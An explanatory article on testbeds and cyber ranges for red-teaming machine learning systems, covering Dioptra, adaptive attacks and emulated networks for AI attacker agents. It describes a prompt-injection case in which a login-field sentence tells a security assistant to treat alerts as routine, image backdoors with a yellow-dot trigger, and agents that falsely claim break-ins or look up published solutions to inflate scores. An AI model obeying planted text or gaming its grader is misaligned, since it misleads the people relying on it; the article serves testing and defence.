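# Testbeds and cyber ranges for red-teaming machine learning systems

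## What is a cyber range, and what does it test about an AI system?

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or programs can practise attacking and defending machines without touching real ones. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a copy of an organisation's local network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages and email. Some ranges combine real hardware with virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The definition in the European Cyber Security Organisation's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025) also includes simulated users doing everyday tasks, so that defenders have to distinguish an intruder's traffic from everyone else's. NIST calls a range a "safe, legal environment". Legality matters because breaking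 into a network without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries.

Organisations use ranges to train security staff and test products. AI systems are now used in them, either as part of the network under attack or as the attacker.

Much AI testing needs no network, only a testbed, which is a controlled, repeatable set-up for experiments. In machine learning, the word usually means software that runs attacks and defences on a single model, such as the US government's Dioptra. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sorts test environments by the evidence they produce. A testbed produces logs and measurements that may hold only for the hardware, software and workload in the experiment. A cyber range produces records of attacks, captured network traffic and the defenders' alarms. This evidence can support conclusions about physical safety only if the simulated attack also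 drives something physical, such as a valve.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses virtual machines as sandboxes to keep the models under test away from its other systems. Operators choose the limits, so a sandbox may still have internet access. In the July 2026 tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, the virtual machines blocked access to the institute's systems but intentionally allowed access to the internet. Singh and colleagues use "AI sandbox" more broadly, for the entire test environment with its monitors, controls and records, so two testers who both report using a sandbox may mean different things.

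### Red teams, agents, harnesses and flags

A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that its defenders learn where it is weak. A bank might hire five specialists to trick its staff out of their passwords and try to reach the payment system. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* says the attackers should also show the defenders, or blue team, what works against the attacks. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the colours to American military war games and describes red-teaming as well understood in cybersecurity but "fuzzier" in AI.

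An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, examines the result and revises the plan, with some form of memory to carry information from one step to the next. An agent told to find a file on a network might run a scan, read the output and use it to choose the next command.

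The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two layers. An agent harness, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. An evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records every step and grades the outcome. People who run security tests often use "harness" to mean both layers plus the controls that keep the agent in bounds.

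A score reflects both the model and its harness. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, reports that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that a mid-tier model in a good harness can match a top-tier one.

A flag is a piece of hidden data whose retrieval proves that an attack succeeded, such as a random string in a file that only an administrator can open. The name comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers compete to find such strings. Flags are useful because an agent may report a break-in that never happened, and a missing flag exposes the error. Anthropic gives a similar example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight, although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

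### One company, three tests

These terms are used for three kinds of test that measure different things. As an example, an invented delivery firm called Marlow Parcels has a public website where customers track parcels, a mail server, sixty office computers and, on an inner part of the network, a database of customers' addresses and payment details. At the depot, a camera photographs each parcel and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) reads the hazard label. At the security desk, two analysts work with an AI assistant that reads alerts from all the machines, summarises them and can disconnect a suspicious computer from the network.

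**The model is the target.** Marlow wants to know whether someone could get a box of lithium batteries past the depot camera as ordinary goods. The testers copy only the classifier onto a testbed and run it on 1,000 photographs of labelled parcels, and it sorts 950 correctly. They then change the pixels in those 950 by amounts too small for a person to notice and run them again. The attack succeeds each time the classifier gives the wrong label, so if it now gets only 570 right, the attack has worked on 380 of the 950, or 40%. The testbed records each original and altered picture, both outputs, the limit on how far a pixel could change and the software versions, so that another team can repeat the experiment. The 40% applies only to this classifier under this attack, and Marlow still does not know whether an outsider could feed an altered image to the camera. Changing pixels requires access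 to the image file. A smuggler would more likely have to print a sticker, which would need a separate experiment.

**The target is a product that contains a model, inside a network.** The exercise tests whether Marlow's defences hold when part of them is AI. Its assistant resembles products already on sale, such as Microsoft Security Copilot, which Lazer and colleagues list among the systems that help analysts sort suspicious emails and respond to incidents. The testers build a range with a copy of the whole network and simulated staff, and a human red team attacks it. One member tries to log in to the website, entering as the username a sentence that tells whoever reads it to treat the next hour's alerts as routine maintenance. The login fails, as the attacker intended, and the sentence is recorded in a log that the assistant reads. This is prompt injection, in which text reaches a model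 as data and the model follows it as an instruction. The red team then uses a stolen password to move towards the customer database.

The range records the network traffic, the alerts, the assistant's inputs and outputs, and when an analyst acted. The red team succeeds if it harms the company, either by copying the database before anyone stops it or by provoking the assistant into cutting off the depot's computers, which halts deliveries. The testers should also run the attack without the planted sentence. If the red team copies the database just as quickly, the assistant's weakness made no difference. If they were testing an AI intrusion detector instead of the assistant, they would count both missed attacks and false alarms, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging everything.

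**An AI agent is the attacker.** The testers plant weaknesses in Marlow's network, hide a flag in the customer database and give the agent a computer with a command line, the address of the website and an instruction to find the flag. A capable agent might find a flaw in the parcel-tracking page, use it to run commands on the web server, find a password there and log in to the database. The harness records each command and its result, and stops the run when the agent reaches its limit on steps or time. The testers then reset the network for the next run. Retrieving the flag counts as full success, but many ranges also score milestones, or intermediate steps, so an agent that took over the web server and then got stuck scores more than one that never got in. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

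The result describes the agent rather than Marlow's security, because the testers chose Marlow's flaws. It is useful to anyone who wants to know what a criminal could do with the agent, so testers often switch off the filters that would normally block harmful requests. ASD's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, counts a test as higher-risk when safeguards are off or reduced, or when the AI has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks. A test with an agent as the attacker usually meets both conditions. A test of Marlow's assistant meets the second, because the assistant can disconnect computers.

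For some years, testers mostly gave agents isolated puzzles instead of ranges. Mahmoud Ghanem, who works on ranges at AISI, says in a talk that the institute moved on from public capture-the-flag puzzles because they were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder has to get past (Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, similarly criticise public benchmarks, which tend to test one skill at a time and seldom require an agent to get in from outside and then spread from machine to machine. Their ranges contain 156 internal machines across eight company-like networks, some with decoys and active defences.

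The same model can undergo all three tests. Researchers could put the language model behind Marlow's assistant alone on a testbed and try to persuade it to break its rules, then have it help defend a range, then have it attack the same range from outside. A good result in one test is little evidence of how the model will do in the others, because a model that resists every manipulation may still be very capable of breaking into a network.

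### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cyber red-teaming?

People call all of this red-teaming, but its practitioners come from two fields that rarely interact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fields should merge, and that AI red-teaming is best understood as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Most of the paper's authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds.

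Their main premise is that an intruder attacks whichever part of a system is easiest to break. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. A red team's defining job is to act like an intruder, so it has to test both the models and the software around them. At Marlow, AI specialists might spend a month refining malicious log entries while the mail server still has its factory password. A conventional team would find the password in an afternoon but might never discover that a sentence in a log can silence the assistant.

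A review of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming suggests that the two are separate trades. No paper in the cyber group described an attack on an AI component. Every paper in the AI group did, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the target or analysing it for ordinary vulnerabilities. Some of this contrast must come from how the papers were sorted, since a paper is presumably in the AI group because it attacks AI. Sorting less easily explains the missing stages, because a team attacking a model can also scan the server it runs on.

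In this account, cyber red teams lack knowledge of how models fail. They need to learn attacks with no close equivalent in ordinary software, such as poisoning the data a model learns from, or inferring from its answers whether a particular person's record was in that data. An ordinary vulnerability tends to come from an isolated mistake that someone can find in the source code, whereas a model's failures may appear only in rare situations, and nobody can read their cause directly from its internals. A model's behaviour can also vary between attempts, so Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised and repeated testing.

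Many of these flaws also have no known fix. Researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade with little progress against them, whereas a small code change often fixes a conventional software flaw. The paper recommends that red teams report such flaws as a class, allow more time before publishing them, and advise owners to build defences around the model, assuming it will sometimes fail. ASD has since taken a similar position on prompt injection, saying that it cannot be fixed and urging controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

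AI red teams lack a realistic picture of the adversary. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) ignores whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. AI red teams also lack settled obligations between testers and system owners, and they don't routinely pass warnings along. In one case, OpenAI patched its model after researchers reported a way to extract training data from it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Cyber teams share well-maintained collections of tools such as Metasploit, while most AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains.

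Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, which holds that AI differs in kind from other software, that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own reward schemes for finding them, and that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. They reply that attackers do not care which department a flaw belongs to, that sound components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that good controls can keep a system secure even if some of its parts are not. Cybersecurity has also had to live with unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in the design of modern processors.

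That reply is convincing for a product inside a network, where the model and the mail server are parts of one target. It is less convincing when no intruder is involved, as when a chatbot deepens a user's depression, and its proponents would themselves call in psychologists for such cases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also borrows from cybersecurity and separates tests of a model from tests of a whole system, but its system-level testing is broader. It covers the entire development of an AI system and examines how technical and social factors interact.

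The argument applies least well when the agent is the attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* is mostly about AI as a target, and it treats AI-driven attacks as one risk among many. In a range that tests an attacking agent, the red team is the system under test. Unlike human red-teamers, an agent can't agree to rules of engagement or be held accountable for breaking them, so the range's operators have to enforce its limits from outside.

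### Who runs these environments

AI developers test their own models, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it tried to measure the maximum cyber capability of several models (ASD, 2026). Government institutes such as AISI test models from more than one company. Defence bodies run ranges, such as the US National Cyber Range, for their own forces. Universities build ranges for research, and Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai have published theirs for anyone to use. Contractors sell ranges as a service. SpecterOps, the security firm behind *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, and AISI credits the firm with helping to design and build the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks. A single test can therefore involve a developer's model, a contractor's network and a government institute's staff.

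## How does a testbed measure attacks on a machine learning model?

The 40% attack success rate for Marlow's depot camera came from one attack on one model. A useful testbed has to produce comparable figures for many kinds of attack. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which supersedes drafts from 2019 and 2023. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still listed it as a current resource in January 2026.

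The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Within each group, it classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Testers choose how much knowledge to give the attacker, and a model that resists black-box attacks may fail against white-box ones.

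### What a testbed has to reproduce

Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model, as the altered parcel photographs did. Testing them takes the fewest resources, because the testbed needs only the model and some test inputs. A black-box attacker can work by trial and error, so testers should report the number of queries along with the success rate. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, design the attack against it, and then try that attack on the real target.

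Some evasion attacks use physical objects. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. To imitate these attacks, a testbed has to vary the angle, distance and lighting, because a sticker that works from only one position is of little use to an attacker. Real attackers may not use mathematics at all. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

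Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data, or the model itself, before anyone uses it. Testing them takes more computing, because the testers usually have to train the model at least twice, with and without the poison. Some poisoning makes the whole model worse, which shows up in standard accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice. If someone adds photographs of battery parcels with a small yellow dot to Marlow's training data, all labelled as ordinary goods, the classifier may learn to label parcels with a yellow dot as ordinary goods and otherwise work normally. Testers therefore need to measure both accuracy on normal parcels and the share of dotted parcels that get the attacker's label. They should also report how much of the training data they poisoned. NIST runs the TrojAI challenge, which tests software for detecting such backdoors.

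Extraction attacks, which NIST classifies as privacy attacks, steal information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. A simple method relies on models tending to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. If the error on the record is below some threshold, the attacker guesses that the model trained on it. The testers know which records were in the training data, so they can count correct guesses and false alarms. With language models, they can also plant canaries (invented, easily recognised strings) in the training data and see whether the model reproduces them. To steal the model itself, an attacker sends it many queries and trains a copy on the outputs. Even an inexact copy can be useful, because the attacker can run white-box attacks on it and try the results on the original.

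Prompt injection works on language models because instructions and data reach them through the same channel. The user may type the malicious text directly, or a third party may plant it in something the model will read, as in Marlow's login records. To test planted text, which is called indirect prompt injection, a testbed needs a working application with documents or tools. AgentDojo provides one and measures how often planted text hijacks an agent.

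Attacks on language models are also harder to score. An image label is right or wrong, but a person or, often, another language model has to judge whether a long answer is harmful. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for these tests, reports buggy implementations, inconsistent assumptions about the attacker, and judging criteria that vary widely or are undisclosed. Published success rates for the same jailbreak may therefore not be comparable.

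### The fast gradient sign attack

The fast gradient sign attack is one of the simplest white-box evasion attacks and a common first test. A tutorial for PyTorch, a machine learning library, uses it to make a classifier mislabel handwritten digits.

The attack relies on the model's loss, L, a number that is small when the model gives the right label a high probability and large when it doesn't. Training changes the model to make the loss smaller. The attack leaves the model alone and changes the picture, x, to make the loss larger. For every pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The altered picture is

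x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The sign function reduces each gradient value to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, ε. On the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale with ε = 4, a value of 120 becomes 124 if brightening it raises the loss, and 116 if darkening it does.

Such small changes work because their effects add up across many pixel values. The loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each gradient times each change. If no value may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which gives a total rise of about ε·Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. As an invented example, suppose the gradients average 2.5 millionths per brightness step in magnitude. At ε = 4, the loss then rises by about 1.5. With the most common loss, the negative logarithm of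 the probability of the right label, that would cut the probability from 90% to about 20%.

The calculation assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, which is only roughly true. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient at each one, and brings the picture back within the permitted limit whenever a step takes it outside.

Testers summarise the result as accuracy under attack, a function of ε:

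A(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test pictures, f(xᵢ′) is the model's label for the altered version of picture i, yᵢ is the correct label, and 1[…] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. At ε = 0, accuracy under attack is the same as ordinary accuracy. Testers usually count a picture that the model got wrong before the attack as wrong at every ε. For Marlow's classifier, the 40% attack success rate corresponds to an accuracy under attack of 57%, because only accuracy under attack includes the 50 photographs it got wrong before the attack. Testers who report only one of these figures should state which one it is.

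### Dioptra, part by part

Measuring A(ε) for one attack takes little work, but testing every combination of, say, six attacks, five defences, four models, three datasets and four values of ε takes 1,440 runs. NIST's *Motivation* gives this "combinatorial explosion" as a reason for building Dioptra, its free software testbed, which lets researchers swap one component without changing the rest.

The components are plugins, which are collections of Python files. Each function in a plugin does one job, such as loading photographs, altering them or counting correct labels. According to NIST's *Plugin Reference*, a researcher writes an ordinary Python function and adds a one-line marker that registers it with Dioptra.

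Dioptra's type system helps plugins from different authors work together. Every input and output has a type, such as "integer" or "list of images", and Dioptra checks that each output matches the input it feeds. This check would catch a workflow that passes an integer to a function expecting an image. NIST's *Plugin Parameter Types* compares it to the checks in modern programming languages.

A type check would miss subtler errors, because a simple user-defined type is just a name. Suppose one plugin produces pixel values from 0 to 255, another expects them from 0 to 1, and both use a type called "image". The check passes, but an attack meant to change each value by 4 steps changes it by only 4/255 of a step, so the model looks almost invulnerable. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* acknowledges that type checks are not enough to make an experiment correct.

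The same document describes how to write an experiment as a structured file with four parts: the types, the parameters, the tasks (which plugins to use) and a graph that connects the output of one step to the input of the next. Dioptra works out the order of the steps from those connections. For Marlow, the steps would be to load the photographs, load the classifier, run the attack and count the correct labels. If ε is a parameter, the same file works for every attack strength.

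NIST's *Dioptra Components* calls such a reusable workflow an entrypoint and a single run with particular settings a job. Each job waits in a queue for a worker, the software environment that runs it on an ordinary or graphics processor. Dioptra stores numerical results as metrics and can save larger outputs, such as the altered photographs, as artifacts.

Researchers can do all this through a web page or by writing a program that sends requests to Dioptra's programming interface. A program is more practical for large comparisons, such as one that requires 1,440 jobs.

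Dioptra users log in with their own accounts, which belong to groups, but so far the only group is "public". NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* described access controls as "coming soon" in July 2024, and NIST's *Dioptra* still does in its description of version 1.1.0. A team that wants to hide its test photographs from the people who built the classifier would probably be wise to run a separate installation.

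To make experiments repeatable, Dioptra automatically saves a snapshot of every component, including plugins, entrypoints and artifacts, and keeps the history of each experiment and its inputs. If someone improves the attack plugin in March, a colleague can still see which version produced February's result. Researchers still have to control randomness themselves, for example by making the random seed a parameter.

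The latest release of Dioptra as of May 2026 was version 1.1.0. NIST intends Dioptra to assess fairness, privacy, safety and explainability as well as security, and suggests uses ranging from developers' own tests to audits and red-teaming. According to ChannelE2E's *NIST unveils new AI model risk testing tool*, NIST said in 2024 that Dioptra could also measure attacks on speech recognition. A plugin can contain almost any Python code, so in principle researchers could test language models too. But NIST's documentation still uses attacks on predictive models as its motivating example, illustrated with image classifiers, and anyone testing a chatbot will probably have to write much of the software themselves.

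### Does the defence work?

Suppose a vendor offers Marlow a defence that saves each photograph as a low-quality JPEG before it reaches the classifier. The compression discards fine detail, including much of the pattern that an attack adds. The testers run the fast gradient sign attack on the undefended classifier, then give the same altered photographs to the classifier with and without the defence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

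| Change per pixel value (ε) | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 93% |
| 2 | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | 57% | 86% |
| 8 | 32% | 79% |

At ε = 4, the defence appears to raise accuracy on attacked photographs by 29 percentage points and lower it on unaltered ones by 2 points. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error on the 57% is about 3 points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance. The 2-point drop could be due to chance, and the testers would need more photographs or a picture-by-picture comparison to be sure it is real.

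So the defence removes most of the effect of these particular alterations. The table does not cover stickers, poisoned training data or photographs from another depot. More seriously, the testers designed the alterations for a classifier without the defence, and an attacker who knew about the compression would design different ones.

Simply rerunning the attack on the defended system can make the result more misleading. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, the attack changes almost nothing, and accuracy stays near 93% at every ε. Testers should distrust accuracy that stays this constant as ε grows. At ε = 128 an attacker could turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which a classifier could label only by guessing, so 93% accuracy there would mean the attack was broken.

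An adaptive attack is one that the testers design around the specific defence. Here they could use backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The attack compresses the picture as usual to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if compression had left the picture unchanged. Because the compressed picture looks much like the original, that gradient is a decent guide to which pixels to change. Suppose this attack, over many small steps, reduces the defended classifier's accuracy to 31% at ε = 4. For a fair comparison, the testers also run a many-step attack on the undefended classifier, whose accuracy falls to 19%, so the defence's measured benefit is now 12 points instead of 29.

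### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

The gap between 29 and 12 illustrates a general problem. An owner needs to know the share of pictures that the model would get right under every permitted change. An attack finds only some of the harmful changes, so accuracy under attack can overstate that share but never understate it. Adding attacks to the list helps, provided that testers count a picture as safe only if the model gets it right under all of them. But the designers of a defence can read the list too, and may end up with a defence that stops little besides those attacks.

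Vassilev and colleagues report that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that another used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences. They recommend that people who propose a defence also try hard to break it, though they admit that this is often difficult and slow. A testbed like Dioptra can run an adaptive attack once someone has written it as a plugin, but a person (or, increasingly, an AI system) still has to study the defence and find its weak point.

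A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound either, since the attack may have been poor. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input, and can prove for some inputs that no change below a certain size would alter that answer. The share of pictures with correct, guaranteed answers is a lower limit on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and its accuracy under the best known attack is an upper limit, provided both use the same measure of size. Defences with these guarantees reduce accuracy and require more computation. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples with their correct labels, also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

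White-box adaptive attacks may be too harsh a test for some systems, since the phishing attackers needed only cropping and blurring. For Marlow's decision about its own camera, a test with printed stickers may well be more useful. A vendor that sells the same defence to thousands of companies has less excuse for skipping white-box adaptive attacks, because attackers will have the time and motive to study that defence.

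### From Armory to private tests

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to make such comparisons routine. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a research programme on defences against deceptive inputs. GARD's testbed, Armory, ran attacks and defences from configuration files in standard software containers, so one team could test another's defence under the same conditions. DARPA released Armory to the public in 2021, and by 2024 was passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA's later programme, SABER, is closer to a cyber range because it aims to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems.

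Civilian testbeds are also moving beyond single classifiers. CESER (2026), the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, announced Stormbreaker in July 2026. It extends an earlier testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems.

Another problem with public test data is that a model may have trained on it. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which also began in July 2026, therefore keeps its data private. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral host (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. This setup allows AITE to use data that nobody could publish, and every model gets the same questions and scoring.

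AITE is still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none measures resistance to attack. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates for the later phases. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

The same arrangement could keep a set of attacks private, which would stop designers from tailoring a defence to them. But the set would still be fixed, and someone would have to examine each defence to write an adaptive attack on it. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from rerunning the test, as they could with a shared Dioptra experiment, so they would have to trust the host.

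In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described another design, which reduces the need for trust. Its "double-blind" evaluations use sealed computing environments to hide the tester's questions from Google and the model's parameters from the tester. Hiding the parameters limits the tester to black-box attacks, unless the attack software can run inside the sealed environment and use the parameters there.

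## How is a simulated network for testing AI agents built?

A range in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company needs working machines, routes between them, planted weaknesses and a way to measure how far the agent got, whereas a testbed such as Dioptra needs little more than a model and its inputs. The range's builders first decide who the attacker is supposed to be, because most of their later choices depend on it.

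### The threat and the layout

The threat model defines where the attacker starts, what they know and what they want. Ghanem says the attacker in AISI's ranges has just gained access, which leaves out methods such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. AgentCyberRange, the set of ranges from Fudan University, has separate tasks for breaking into a web application and for spreading through a company's internal network.

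Builders also choose how much to tell the agent. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. At the lowest, the agent gets only an entry address and an objective. The middle level adds a network map, and the highest lists the vulnerable services, their known flaws and any necessary passwords. The best agent's success rate rose from 20% at the middle level to 56% at the highest, so anyone describing a range should state which level it used.

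Company networks usually have several segments with firewalls between them. A typical AgentCyberRange network has about 20 machines in three to seven segments, and only a few machines connect one segment to another. An agent has to take over one of these machines to reach the next segment, a step called pivoting. Of the 156 machines in the eight networks, 43 are on an intended attack route and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services.

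In many capture-the-flag puzzles, every machine can reach every other, so one scan reveals the whole network. Ghanem points out that puzzle designers leave out long exploration because human players find it boring, although AI agents may get stuck there. He also wants clues that connect distant parts of a network, such as a document on one machine that describes another segment. Software that assembles ranges from stock parts has trouble producing clues that fit together this well.

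Adding machines to a network slows attacks more than it prevents them. Jiang and colleagues placed the same attack routes in networks with about 7 to 50 visible machines. Success rates fell by about 10 percentage points for each of four models, while the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. In a large network, a tight limit on steps or time may therefore determine whether an attack succeeds.

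### Simulation or emulation?

People often use "simulated network" to mean either a simulation or an emulation. A simulation is an abstract model of a network. It might consist of a list of machines, a record of who controls each one, and rules such as "an attacker who controls the web server and tries the stored password gains control of the file server 80% of the time". The agent chooses actions from a menu, and the program updates the list. An emulation runs real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines, and the agent can type any command.

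CybORG is a "gym", a practice environment for agents that learn by trial and error. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supporting attackers and defenders in both simulation and emulation. Agents that learn this way may need a huge amount of practice. A million simulated actions would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each, while a million real commands would take about 58 days at five seconds each. Researchers can therefore train an agent in simulation, then use emulation to check whether what it learned works on real software.

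Training in a simulation may often fail to prepare an agent for a real network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that agents trained on fixed menus of abstract actions do not transfer to real infrastructure. Agents based on language models also have less need for a simulation, because they can already use a command line. A simulation would hide much of what testers want to see, such as an agent misreading an error message or finding a route that nobody planned. The ranges in the rest of this section are all emulations.

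An emulation can use containers, which share the host computer's operating-system kernel, or full virtual machines, which each run their own. Containers use fewer computing resources. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with 32 processor cores, but did not include attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts. According to Ghanem, AISI rejected containers with extra networking software because it wanted other operating systems and realistic monitoring. It chose virtual machines on dedicated physical servers.

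Full virtual machines need more hardware. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory could run about 50 Windows machines on each server before performance suffered, often because of disk speed, as Nichols, Spakes and colleagues (2022) report in *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning*.

### Weaknesses, users and defenders

A planted weakness may be a software flaw, a careless setting or a password left in a file. AgentCyberRange's web applications contain 110 software flaws: 56 already public, 18 previously undisclosed and 36 that the researchers created. They created one by removing a safety check from a function in the blogging software WordPress that an agent can reach only after getting into the administrators' area. Public flaws test whether an agent can apply published knowledge, which it can't do by copying a write-up when the flaw is new.

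Real software also has flaws that nobody planted. During the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. An automatic grader that recognises only the planned flaws would miss such a flaw, so Liu and colleagues checked unplanned findings by hand.

The simulated users who give an intruder cover are usually scripts that log in, send email and open files at plausible times.

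The builders then decide whether to include active defenders. AISI's ranges have none, and AISI notes that an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. Failures are easier to interpret when nobody is interfering, but a success is little evidence that the agent could breach a well-defended company. Ghanem says that an agent's ability to avoid detection is probably the first thing he would want to check.

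Some AgentCyberRange networks include antivirus software that blocks suspicious files. Some machines restart periodically, so an attacking agent loses its access unless it has prepared a way back in. In some networks, an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

### Scoring, logging and reset

The grader needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Liu and colleagues tell the agent to leave a marker file on every machine it takes over, and a program checks for the files. A marker in a folder that only an administrator can write to proves full control of the machine. Jiang and colleagues hide an objective on each vulnerable machine and count the objectives in order as milestones.

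Reading a secret is easier than doing damage with it. Ghanem wants ranges to check for real effects, such as whether stolen data left the network or whether an emulated industrial controller changed its behaviour.

Builders also need a log of what the agent did. In AgentCyberRange, a relay between the agent and its model records every request, response, tool call and error in the same format for every agent. It also records why each run ended, so that researchers can tell whether the agent failed or the server crashed. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents on a commercial training network, eight of ten runs with one model ended early because of dropped connections and stalled tools. They also invalidated a run that had captured 19 of 27 flags, because the agent had looked up published solutions, which the score alone would not have shown.

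Recording the network's own traffic can be difficult. Nichols and colleagues discovered that their virtualisation software was passing messages directly between machines on the same server, bypassing the switch that recorded them, so they rerouted the traffic through the switch. Overloaded servers also made some clocks drift, and the team had to correct for this when scoring. If one clock records an attack at 10:03 and another records the alert at 10:02, a correct detection looks like a false alarm.

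An agent may leave behind files, changed passwords and stopped services after a run. Builders undo these changes by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's state. At Oak Ridge, restoring from memory was much faster than reloading from disk. Replacing every machine's image to test a different product took about eight hours at first and later less than one hour.

Runs that start from the same state can turn out differently. In one AgentCyberRange network, GPT-5.5 attacked a service with a standard tool and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Testers need to run the same attack many times, so resetting the network has to take little time and compute.

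### Oak Ridge's range for AI security tools

Oak Ridge built its range before language-model agents could attack networks. The laboratory used it for two prize challenges, supported by the US Navy, that used attacks to test and compare security products based on machine learning.

The first challenge tested malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them harmless. About 1,000 of the malicious files were new, so no detector could recognise them from a list of known malware. For each test, according to *AI ATAC 1* by Bridges, Weber and colleagues, the range started a fresh virtual machine with one detector installed, delivered one file, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file, waited about 90 seconds more and closed the machine. Using a fresh machine each time kept one infection from affecting the next result.

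Testing eight detectors required 800,000 trials, which would have taken about four and a half years to run one at a time. The team ran about 2,000 at once and finished each detector in 15 hours. Most of the detectors caught about half of the malware. Those that matched files against known malware caught only about 4% of the new files, and those based on machine learning caught roughly ten times that share.

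The second challenge tested about a dozen network intrusion detectors. Professional testers and automated tools attacked vulnerable machines while a splitter sent every detector an identical copy of the traffic. The team mixed in real background traffic to represent more than 1,000 users, and in some tests quadrupled it. They also varied how stealthy the attacks were.

In both challenges, Nichols and colleagues put most of their design effort into removing accidental clues. A detector that learns from data can use any difference between harmless and malicious examples, including one that exists only in the experiment. If most of the harmless files had been documents and most of the malicious ones programs, a detector could have scored well by telling documents from programs. The team therefore gave both groups a similar mix of file types.

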